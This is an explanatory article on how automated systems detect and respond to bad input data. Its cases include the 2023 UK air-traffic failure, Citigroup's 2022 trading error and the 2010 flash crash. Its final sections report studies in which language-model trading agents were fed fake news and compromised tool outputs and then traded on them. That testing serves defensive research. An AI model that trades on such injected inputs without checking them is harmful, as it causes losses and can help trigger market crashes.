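| What the check measures | Missing | Typing error | Swapped with another value in the column | Extreme value | Wrong unit |
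|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of values present | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Values within the range seen before | 0 | – | – | 0.35 | 0 |
| Values on the list seen before | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Agreement with other columns in the row | 0 | 0.51 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Match with the usual distribution | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| A language model's judgment of each value | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

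A dash means that the check did not apply. The wrong unit made each number 100 times too small, but the range check caught none of these errors because the values stayed within the normal range. The Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data had a similar error. Checking against the list of known values missed the swaps because a swapped value is, by definition, on the list. Comparing columns within a row caught swaps best, and the score fell by more than half because an error in either of two linked columns breaks the link.

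The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, caught everything except missing values, which the simplest check in the table already covers. It is the only really new tool in the comparison, since the others refine ideas that Deequ and Google's system already used. But it needs a separate request for every value, so Jung and colleagues left it out of their next experiment, on 745,380 patient records, where one pass would have taken about 33 million requests.

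These results are probably better than a company could expect in practice. In the experiment, half the values in a column were wrong, and a fault that affects only 1 per cent of them changes the scores much less. The checks also learned from data with no added errors, while Shankar and colleagues note that most companies don't have clean reference data. The experiment measured how the scores respond to errors, but not how often they would fall on an ordinary day and cause a false alarm.

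### From bad data to bad decisions

Jung and colleagues used the larger table of synthetic records to measure how errors affect a model's predictions of which patients had fallen. They trained the model on clean data, then added five kinds of error to its live inputs at once, including missing nursing assessments, wrong risk categories and ages 100 years too low. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a patient who fell above one who did not, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

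| Share of values wrong | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the ranking | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.776 |

The model tolerated small amounts of corruption well. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the range check's score dropped by 0.05 but the model's accuracy dropped by only 0.011. Many of the errors that data alarms correctly report therefore make little difference, which is one reason the alarms are so often unhelpful. Since all five errors were present together, the experiment can't show which did the most damage.

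The broadest study of how data errors affect machine-learning models is *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022), which tested fifteen learning algorithms against six aspects of data quality, with errors in the training data, the live data or both. According to a later review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), the 2022 study found that missing values had a significant effect and that redundant data brought no benefit. It also found that wrong labels, meaning wrong answers attached to training examples, did substantial damage, particularly once they exceeded 20 per cent of the training data. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) found in one application that worse training data could make a model break down entirely, and that several ways of degrading the data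 had similar effects. A model's tolerance of small errors therefore has limits, which have to be measured for each application.

None of these experiments measured harm. A hospital can't work out how many more patients would fall when accuracy drops from 0.879 to 0.776, because that depends on what the nurses do with the predictions. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though some are worse than others. Ordering 50 salads too many wastes 50 salads, while ordering 50 too few loses 50 sales and perhaps some customers. According to the 2026 study, the consequences for decisions are only "beginning to be explored".

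In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed practitioners about their work and introduced the term "data cascades" for data problems whose effects build up in later stages of a project. Interviews can provide accounts of these effects but can't measure them.

Unity Software, which makes tools for video games and sells advertising in them, is one of the few companies to have put a figure on the damage. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to find players who are likely to respond to an advertisement. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2022, Unity (2022) disclosed that a fault in its platform had made the tool less accurate, and that part of the tool's training data had lost its value, "due in part to us ingesting bad data from a large customer". Unity said it had "built more for growth and less for resiliency", and expected the two problems to cost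 it about $110 million that year.

The $110 million was a forecast that covered both one customer's bad data and the platform fault. Unity did not divide it between them, though it is often quoted as the cost of the bad data alone. Revenue growth slowed from 36 per cent in the first quarter (Unity, *Company delivered record quarter with $320 million in revenue*, 2022) to 9 per cent in the second (Unity, 2022). By that summer Unity had fixed the data problems, but it still lowered its revenue forecast for the year to between $1.3 billion and $1.35 billion. It attributed the cut to the economy and to the difficulty of predicting when its advertising business would recover (Unity, 2022).

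## Choosing when to reject a value and what to do next

How strict a check should be can be calculated from the costs of refusing a good value and of acting on a false one.

### The rejection threshold

Suppose an agent estimates a probability p that a value is false. If acting on a false value costs A and refusing a good one costs R, then on average acting costs p × A and refusing costs (1 − p) × R. Refusing is cheaper when

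p > R / (R + A)

In spring the seedlings in the greenhouse are worth $990. When the controller rejects a reading, it switches the heater off and calls out a member of staff, which costs $10. It should therefore reject a reading when the probability that the reading is corrupted is above 10/(10 + 990), or 1 per cent.

On a January night the air is so cold that the heater can't overheat the greenhouse, so acting on a false low reading only wastes $100 of fuel. But if the controller rejects a correct reading and switches the heater off, frost kills $900 worth of plants before anyone arrives. The controller should now reject the reading only if the probability that it is false is above 900/(900 + 100), or 90 per cent. If there is an even chance that the thermometer is stuck, the controller should switch the heater off in spring but leave it on in January.

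A should include only the harm that refusing would prevent. Schiaparelli's designers believed that the lander would crash without its radar. If they were right, refusing false radar data would have prevented no harm, so A would be zero and the threshold 100 per cent. Given that belief, it was logical to use radar data that the software had reason to doubt.

### Why most alarms are false

People tend to overestimate p after an alarm because they forget how rare faults are. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is false, and a check catches 99 per cent of false readings but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of good ones. These are the numbers for a million readings:

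| | False readings | Good readings | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| One check raises an alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent checks both raise an alarm | 98 | 100 | 49% |

After one alarm, the probability of a fault is 99/(99 + 9,999), or 0.98 per cent, which is just below the threshold for the greenhouse in spring. So the controller should act on the reading despite the alarm, even though acting on a false reading costs 99 times as much as a needless callout.

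*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the reasoning from a medical test example to programs that search computer logs for intruders. Axelsson assumed a site with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. A program that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms.

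He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such programs more than the detection rate does, and the same is true of the check in the table. Perfect detection would add one real alarm to the existing 99, while cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current number would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1 to 9 per cent.

A second check helps so much because it removes 99 per cent of the first check's false alarms, but the pair misses about two false readings in a hundred instead of one. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose one in ten of the first check's false alarms comes from someone opening the greenhouse door, which always sets off the second check too. About 1,090 good readings then trigger both checks, and only 8 per cent of double alarms are real. Repeating the first check on the thermometer's next reading may not help much either,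 because the door is probably still open.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for companies. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting makes sense when more evidence is easy to get and a delay does little harm, as with the agent that listens again before choosing a door.

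### Seven fallbacks

Once an agent has refused a value, it still has to do something. The main options differ in how long they stay safe.

| Fallback | Safe when | For how long | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last good value | The quantity changes slowly | Until it could have changed by more than the safety margin | The held value goes stale |
| Switch source | The other source doesn't share the fault | As long as the other source works | Both sources fail together |
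| Widen the uncertainty | The policy takes uncertainty into account | Until no action is safe across the whole range | The range grows too wide, or the agent lets a bad source back in |
| Act in smaller or slower steps | Nothing urgent needs a large step | Until the small errors add up | The agent responds too slowly to a real change |
| Do only what someone can undo | Someone will notice the mistake | Until the chance to undo it passes | Others act on the result first |
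| Ask a person | The person knows more than the agent and has time to answer | Until the agent needs the answer | Too many questions arrive together |
| Stop | Standing still is harmless | Until someone needs the service | The stopped agent gets in the way, or many stop at once |

An engineer can work out how long a held value is safe by dividing the safety margin by the fastest possible rate of change. If the last good reading was 18 °C and the heater is warming the greenhouse by 2 °C an hour, it takes 17/2 = 8.5 hours to reach the 35 °C that kills the seedlings. With the door open in January, the greenhouse could reach freezing in about 22 minutes. The end of a hold can be dangerous too. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers held an angle for 1.2 seconds and then accepted a new one without checking it.

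A more careful way to hold a value is to widen its uncertainty over time. The controller can raise the upper limit of its temperature estimate by 2 °C an hour and switch the heater off when that limit approaches 35 °C. This doesn't help a controller whose rule uses only a single number.

Limiting the size of actions helps even when no check has noticed a problem. Suppose the supermarket's program can change its salad order by at most 20 per cent a day. On the day the forecasts switch to Fahrenheit, it orders 120 salads instead of 580. The order would take ten days to reach 580, which gives staff time to notice. But the limit also applies to correct forecasts. If the temperature really jumps from 20 to 30 °C and customers want 200 salads, the shop has only 120.

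An order that the shop can cancel until noon gives similar protection, provided that someone looks at it before noon.

Asking a person works well for occasional, unrelated doubts, but it can fail when many agents ask at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard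 lights flashing.

Such a backlog builds up quickly. If thirty requests arrive each minute and staff can answer ten, 200 are waiting after ten minutes, and the last car in the queue will wait another twenty minutes. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the system had coped with smaller power cuts. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can proceed with less hesitation.

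During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. Stopping out of the way is much safer than stopping wherever doubt arises. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, noted that some stranded taxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of frozen cars could cause obstructions during an earthquake, flood or fire. Stopping can also do harm without blocking anything, as when many trading firms paused at the same time during the share-price crash of May 2010.

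### Preparing a fallback in advance

Engineers who can't trust a complicated controller sometimes pair it with a simple, thoroughly tested one. In the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the complicated controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. The simple controller may be slow or wasteful, but engineers understand it well enough to show that it is safe.

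A greenhouse could have a mechanical switch that cuts off the heater at 30 °C. The limit has to be well below 35 °C because the heater stays hot for a while after it loses power. The switch also needs its own temperature sensor. If the monitor and the simple controller both rely on the stuck thermometer, they will receive a steady 18 °C reading and never act. The architecture was designed mainly for faults in the complicated controller. It protects against bad data only if the monitor or the simple controller has an independent source of data.

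Cloud-computing companies try to avoid needing a handover. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says a system has static stability if it keeps working normally, without changing anything, when something it depends on fails. AWS's *Best practices for creating highly available workloads* illustrates this with servers in several zones. If a service needs six servers and has two in each of three zones, losing a zone leaves four, and the company has to start two more during the emergency. Keeping three in each zone means six remain after the same loss, so the company doesn't need to start any.

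The second arrangement needs nine servers instead of six, or eight if they are spread over four zones. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* says that starting replacements only when needed costs less but is less effective in a large failure. Replacement works only if the system that starts new servers is working and the remaining zones have room for them. For the same reason, AWS's *Static stability* says the most reliable recovery methods are those that require the fewest changes.

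Static stability protects against a source that disappears. If the source keeps sending false data, a system that carries on as normal will act on that data, so the system also needs to check it.

### The UK air-traffic failure of 28 August 2023

Even a backup that is always ready can fail if it receives the same data as the main system. This happened on a busy public holiday at NATS, the company that controls most civil air traffic over the UK. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

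Airlines file a flight plan for each flight, listing waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the organization that coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds waypoints and sends NATS both the airline's list and the longer one. A program at NATS then finds the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it on for display to controllers.

At 8:32 the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied fully with international rules. The program processed it in these steps:

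1. It identified a waypoint called APSOV as the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
2. It searched the longer list for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so it was not on the airline's list, and the program rejected it.
3. It tried ETRAT and rejected it for the same reason.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. DVL was on the airline's list, so the program accepted it. But the airline's DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.
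5. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The program treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, so that no false data would reach controllers.

The backup took over immediately, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software. About 20 seconds after the plan arrived, nothing was processing flight plans automatically.

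NATS then relied on several fallbacks at once. Staff entered data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, but this became less accurate as aircraft changed their speed, height or route. NATS therefore restricted traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. In its investigation, NATS argued that storing more data would have made little difference, because the extra data would have been out of date by the time controllers needed it.

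Restarting the program didn't help. Messages waited in a queue until the program confirmed that it had processed them, and it never confirmed this one. Whenever engineers reconnected the program, the queue resent the same plan and the program stopped again.

The engineer who could restart the whole system was on call at home and did not arrive until 11:47. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39. The manufacturer's engineers worked out that one message was arriving repeatedly, and by 12:58 they had shown NATS how to isolate it and let the others through. According to NATS, nobody yet understood what was wrong with the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

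The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. Some did not get home until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure that day.

### Should the system have stopped?

The program was right to reject the route it had calculated, because the exit came before the entry, which is impossible, and a false route on a controller's screen could be dangerous. It is much less clear that the program should have stopped processing all the other flight plans.

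NATS defended the decision to stop the system, saying that the error had interrupted the checks that would normally have sent the plan for manual handling. The software also couldn't tell whether one plan was affected or many, it said, and stopping set off an alarm so that an engineer could investigate. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones often amend earlier ones. The panel considered these arguments at length but concluded that the design should have quarantined the plan or otherwise kept it from stopping the system. With hindsight, Frequentis Comsoft agreed that the backup should not have received data that had already stopped the main program.

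The best evidence for the panel's view emerged after it had finished its report. In June 2024, NATS ran the same plan through the original 2018 version of the software. That version detected that the result was nonsensical, sent the plan to staff and continued processing the others. The manufacturer had largely rewritten the software in 2021, and the new version lacked this check, which NATS had not known existed.

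The rejection threshold also favors quarantining one plan over stopping the program. Staff already entered a small number of rejected plans by hand every day. At 60 plans an hour on seven terminals, each took about seven minutes, so refusing one plan adds very little work. Refusing all of them cost tens of millions of pounds. Even if passing on a false route would do 20 times as much harm as stopping, the program should stop only if the chance of passing one on is above about 5 per cent. The software had processed more than 15 million plans without this error, and NATS installed no upgrades that day, so one failure was weak evidence that other plans were affected.

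This calculation relies on hindsight about R. A stop that an engineer could fix in ten minutes would have caused far less disruption, and the designers may have expected one like that. The disruption grew because the queue kept sending the plan and NATS took four hours to call the people who understood why.

A quarantine would have had to keep the plan, hold any later changes to the same flight with it, and alert someone. The program normally delivers data four hours before controllers need it, so staff would probably have had time to enter the plan by hand. The program could address NATS's worry about a wider fault by stopping if, say, ten plans failed within a few minutes. This would not catch a fault that produced false but believable routes. Such faults are more likely just after a software change, when stopping at the first error may be the better choice.

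NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to enter 80 per cent of the normal volume by hand, and that they would make more errors than the program. The panel accepted that hiring them was not worthwhile. NATS has since corrected the software, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) lists all 34 of the panel's recommendations as complete or part of continuing practice.

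On 30 July 2025 NATS had a different failure, related to radar, and switching to the backup worked. *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting* (Topham, 2025) quotes NATS as saying that it reduced traffic during the switch to ensure safety. The fault lasted only 20 minutes, but it led to more than 150 cancellations and thousands of delays, according to CIR Magazine's *Airlines demand answers over air traffic control outage*.

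## Bad prices and false news in automated trading

Trading programs buy and sell shares faster than a person could approve each order, so a wrong input can cause thousands of trades before anyone notices. Suppose a share trades at $50. If someone tells a program to sell 1,000,000 shares instead of 1,000, it sells a thousand times too many and drives the price down. If a price feed wrongly shows $55, a program that always offers to buy slightly below the current price offers $54.90, and other traders sell to it at once. If a false headline reports fraud at the company, a program that reads the news sells at whatever price it can get. All these orders are valid, and nothing in them shows the error behind them.

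### Controls before and after a trade

Brokers, trading firms and exchanges each apply checks of their own.

| Control | How it works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The firm or broker blocks an order above a set size or value | Many small orders in the same direction |
| Price collar | The firm or exchange rejects an order priced too far from the latest market price | An order based on a wrong price, if the collar uses the same wrong price |
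| Trading pause | The exchange stops trading in a share whose price moves too far too quickly | A slower fall |
| Cancelled trade | The exchange reverses a trade afterwards | A mistaken trade at a believable price |

Cancelling trades afterwards can leave people unsure for hours whether their trades will stand. After the crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from those just before the crash. Someone who had sold at half the earlier price was within that limit, so the sale stood.

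Regulators require some of these controls. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) summarizes the main rules. In the United States, the market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

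### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The order-entry program had one field for the dollar value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so this created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

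The trader checked the total, but looked at only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the outside feed that supplied this price was unavailable, and the program used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected, and hid the typing error it should have exposed. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

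A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and most were soft blocks, which a trader can. The soft block on the value of the whole basket would have been the most useful warning, but it also depended on the missing price, so it showed only that the value was unavailable. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A last window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

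The program passed the orders to an algorithm that splits a large sale into small pieces and sells them over the day, and the algorithm worked as designed.

| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Never suspended during the sale | $24.6 billion |
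| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied a $2 billion limit to each company's shares separately. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, which was below that limit. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped everything. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the incident.

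Selling in small pieces limited the damage. In 14 minutes the algorithm sold less than 1 per cent of what it had accepted. Its controls also suspended 242 of the 284 orders while it was selling. One of these controls stopped trading in a share whose price had moved by 15 per cent. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 per cent in the volatile markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

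The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how monitoring failed to catch the mistake. The monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The usual monitoring desk was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. They were busy asking other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. The trader found the mistake after seeing an unexpected position in a separate risk system, and cancelled the orders at 9:10.

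An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid the two regulators about £62 million in fines. Within two weeks it added the basket limit and cut the limit for a single company's shares to $250 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticized the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order from one system to the next. The selling algorithm failed because of bad input, and would have handled a $58 million order without trouble. The order-entry program is much harder to call competent, since typing errors are among the most predictable inputs it receives.

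### False headlines

A news report is harder to check than an order size, because true news can also be sudden and surprising. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena report that US shares lost $136 billion in value within minutes, and attribute the fall to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. Prices recovered within minutes, so the lasting losses fell on those who sold during the dip. People can also sell on a headline, so the size of the fall doesn't show how much of the selling was automatic.

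Checking where the report came from would not have helped, because the account was genuine. Checking a second source would have helped, but a trader who waits for one may lose money if the report is true. Suppose that selling on a false report costs a trader 1 per cent, and failing to sell on a true one costs 5 per cent. By the rejection threshold, the trader should ignore the report only if the chance that it is false exceeds 5/(5 + 1), or 83 per cent. Selling on a doubtful headline may therefore be a sensible policy for a program's owner, even if the market would be better off if everyone waited.

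False news can spread by accident. *Testimony of James J. Angel* (Angel, 2010), given to the US Senate, describes how in September 2008 a Florida newspaper mistakenly published an old story about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy filing. The airline's share price temporarily fell by more than 75 per cent. Checking the age of such a story can catch the error only if the story still carries its original date.

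### The pauses of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 9 per cent and recovered within the hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, collects three reports on the crash, written with the SEC, in its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The main report came out on 30 September 2010.

Some of the most important buyers in a falling market are firms that buy when prices dip and sell when they rebound. They earn a small fraction of a cent per share, so trading on a wrong price can quickly cost them more than they make. The regulators' report found that these firms considered data integrity their "number one concern". Their programs automatically stopped trading when the data looked questionable.

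Market data looked questionable on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) says that heavy trading delayed the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities by 5 to 20 seconds or more, for over five minutes. The exchange's private feeds were hardly delayed.

A delay in one feed matters more when prices move quickly. Suppose a firm compares the two feeds and stops trading if they differ by more than 20 cents. On a calm day a share might move 1 cent in ten seconds, so a ten-second delay doesn't trigger the check. In a crash the share might fall 60 cents in ten seconds, and the same delay would make the firm stop trading. The check is therefore most likely to stop the firm from buying during a crash, when sellers most need buyers.

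In Angel's account, firms that detected the data problems stopped trading, while the others continued. When their sell orders arrived, few buyers were left, and prices plunged. Other trades went through at prices far too high, including one in the auction house Sotheby's at $100,000 a share.

How much of the crash came from bad data is disputed. The regulators did not conclude that the late quotes caused it, and they described many of the pauses as responses to the fall in prices itself. The firms had good reason to stop in either case. Suppose a pause costs a firm $1,000 in lost profit, and trading on false prices would cost it $99,000. The firm should stop if the chance that the prices are false exceeds 1 per cent. If its absence also costs sellers $32,000, counting their loss would raise the threshold to 25 per cent. No firm has to count the sellers' loss, and each firm that leaves makes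 the next departure more harmful.

Angel, who sat on the board of a stock exchange, proposed slowing the whole market whenever the data feeds fall behind, which would stop sellers as well as buyers. The main exchange for share-index futures stopped both that day when it halted trading in its largest contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed.

### Language-model traders with false inputs

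Some newer trading agents use a language model to read prices and news and choose each trade. By September 2026, the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and the most widely used design, TradingAgents, took over four minutes to make a decision. None of the designs both recorded where its news came from and required a second source.

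None of the seven designs that came with code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that don't send real orders, so the missing limits matter only if someone connects one to a broker without adding them.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested how false inputs affect trading agents in a backtest, which replays past prices. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade shares in about 100 large US companies over one October. An "adaptive" agent chose its own steps, while a "procedural" one followed a fixed sequence.

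| Agent | Input | Return over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Correct prices | 7.8% |
| Adaptive | Correct prices and real news | 11.6% |
| Adaptive | Correct prices and fake news | 5.3% |
| Adaptive | Told that it holds none of a certain share | 9.8% |
| Procedural | Correct prices | 0.9% |
| Procedural | Told that it always holds a certain share | −61.0% |

The false holdings work like the stuck greenhouse thermometer, because the reading never responds to what the agent does. The procedural agent sold the stock, read that it still owned the shares, and sold again. The backtest allowed it to sell borrowed shares, so it built up an enormous debt in a stock whose price was rising. Comparing the reported holding with its own record of sales would have exposed the fault after one trade.

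The adaptive agent made the opposite error and kept buying. Prices happened to rise that month, so it earned more than it did with correct data. Profit over one month is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent handles bad data. The growth of its largest holding from 39 to 63 per cent of its portfolio is a better sign of trouble. The procedural agent's fake-news result is also hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues call its 5.8 per cent return close to normal, but it returned about 1 per cent on clean data in their other tests.

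In another test, a compromised tool reported that Microsoft and Apple had each fallen by about 60 per cent in a day. The adaptive agent spent 78 per cent of its cash on the two shares. When the tool reported a full recovery the next day, the agent sold everything, and a day later it wrongly counted the Apple shares among its holdings. A simple check on how fast prices were changing would have flagged the first reported drop.

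Wang and Saxena studied only news. They told each of three models that it held 300 shares, showed it recent prices and a headline, and asked for one order. The false headlines were an invented report of an SEC investigation and four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

| False item | GPT-5.6 Luna sells | DeepSeek V4 Flash sells | Gemini 3.5 Flash sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
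| Press release about the company Emulex (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet (2013) | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet in the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually wrote that the tweet and the Pentagon report needed confirmation, so a language model can respond to unconfirmed news with appropriate caution. But Luna sold everything in response to the Emulex release, which had cut the company's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

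The Associated Press tweet in this test referred to "the President" instead of naming Obama, as the original had. With his name restored, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It had apparently recognized a famous event instead of judging the claim, and such recognition would not help against a new hoax. Tests with well-known hoaxes can therefore make a model look more skeptical than it is.

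### One headline and 400 agents

An agent with 300 shares can't move a market by itself, and in a backtest its orders have no effect on prices. Wang and Saxena therefore simulated a market in which up to 800 agents follow the decisions the researchers had measured. The share is always worth $100. Other participants, called value traders, buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference from $100. Each agent decides once every four minutes, at staggered times.

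By a rough calculation, one false headline should push the simulated price about $5.80 below $100. About 14 in 15 of the 400 agents see the headline and each sells 300 shares, which makes 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, so they match that selling only when the price is about $94.20. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6 per cent on average, probably because the shares were sold in orders of 300 and each order moved the price more once the market was volatile.

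Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused one in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 92 per cent with 200 and every run with 400. They then added four controls:

- Confirmation: an agent acts on a headline only if a second source supports it.
- Loss limit: an agent that has lost 3 per cent stops trading, and none may hold more than 300 shares.
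- Fast halt: after an unusually sharp fall, simple code freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes without consulting the model.
- Exchange pause: trading stops for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5 per cent either side of its recent average. US exchanges apply this rule to large companies' shares.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The two right-hand columns cover cases with a large sale by someone else and no false news.

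| Control | False headline | 120,000 shares sold in 10 minutes | 220,000 shares sold in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Confirmation | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Requiring a second source to confirm the headline removes its effect but does not help when the agents react to falling prices. It also works only if the second source is independent. When half the agents accepted the headline anyway, for example because another outlet had copied it, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs.

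The exchange did not pause trading after the headline, because the average price it uses as a reference fell along with the share price. A share that loses 1.5 per cent a minute is down 9 per cent after six minutes but stays within 4 per cent of its average over the previous five minutes. Ordinary pre-trade limits would not help either, because a sale of 300 shares at $100 is worth only $30,000.

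The loss limit worked because it stopped the agents without selling their shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a more familiar rule, which sells the whole position after a 3 per cent loss. Under this rule, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, as each wave of sales triggered the next.

The fast halt succeeds in the simulation because it removes agents that are mostly selling, while the value traders keep buying. In 2010, automatic stops probably made the crash worse because the firms that stopped included many of the buyers. In one of Wang and Saxena's variations, with half as many value traders and no agents, the sale of 220,000 shares lowered the price by 18.4 per cent instead of 9.2. A halt that also stopped the buyers could therefore do as much harm as the agents did.

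On quiet days with 400 agents in the market, the halt also stopped trading by mistake 0.6 times an hour for DeepSeek and 2.4 times an hour for Gemini, which trades more.

### Models that make the same mistake

Adding more traders makes a market price more accurate if their mistakes are unrelated. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far this fails for language models. They took the part of each model's order that the gap between price and true value does not explain, which can be called its deviation. For N traders,

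variance of the average deviation = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's deviation and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' deviations. Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second, just as adding sensors of the same kind doesn't reduce the failures they share. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. This makes ρ about 0.48, so even a very large crowd averages out deviations only about as well as two independent traders would.

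In the tests, pairs of more capable models deviated in more similar ways, and having the same maker made no clear difference. If this is right, neither better models nor using models from different companies will solve the problem. The evidence is thin, though, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models.

They also simulated a market in which the true value of a share jumps from $100 to $120 and later falls to $90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. With neutral commentary, the models kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders alone did. Then every model received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average mispricing was five to seven times that of noise traders alone. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right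 direction only 42 per cent of the time.

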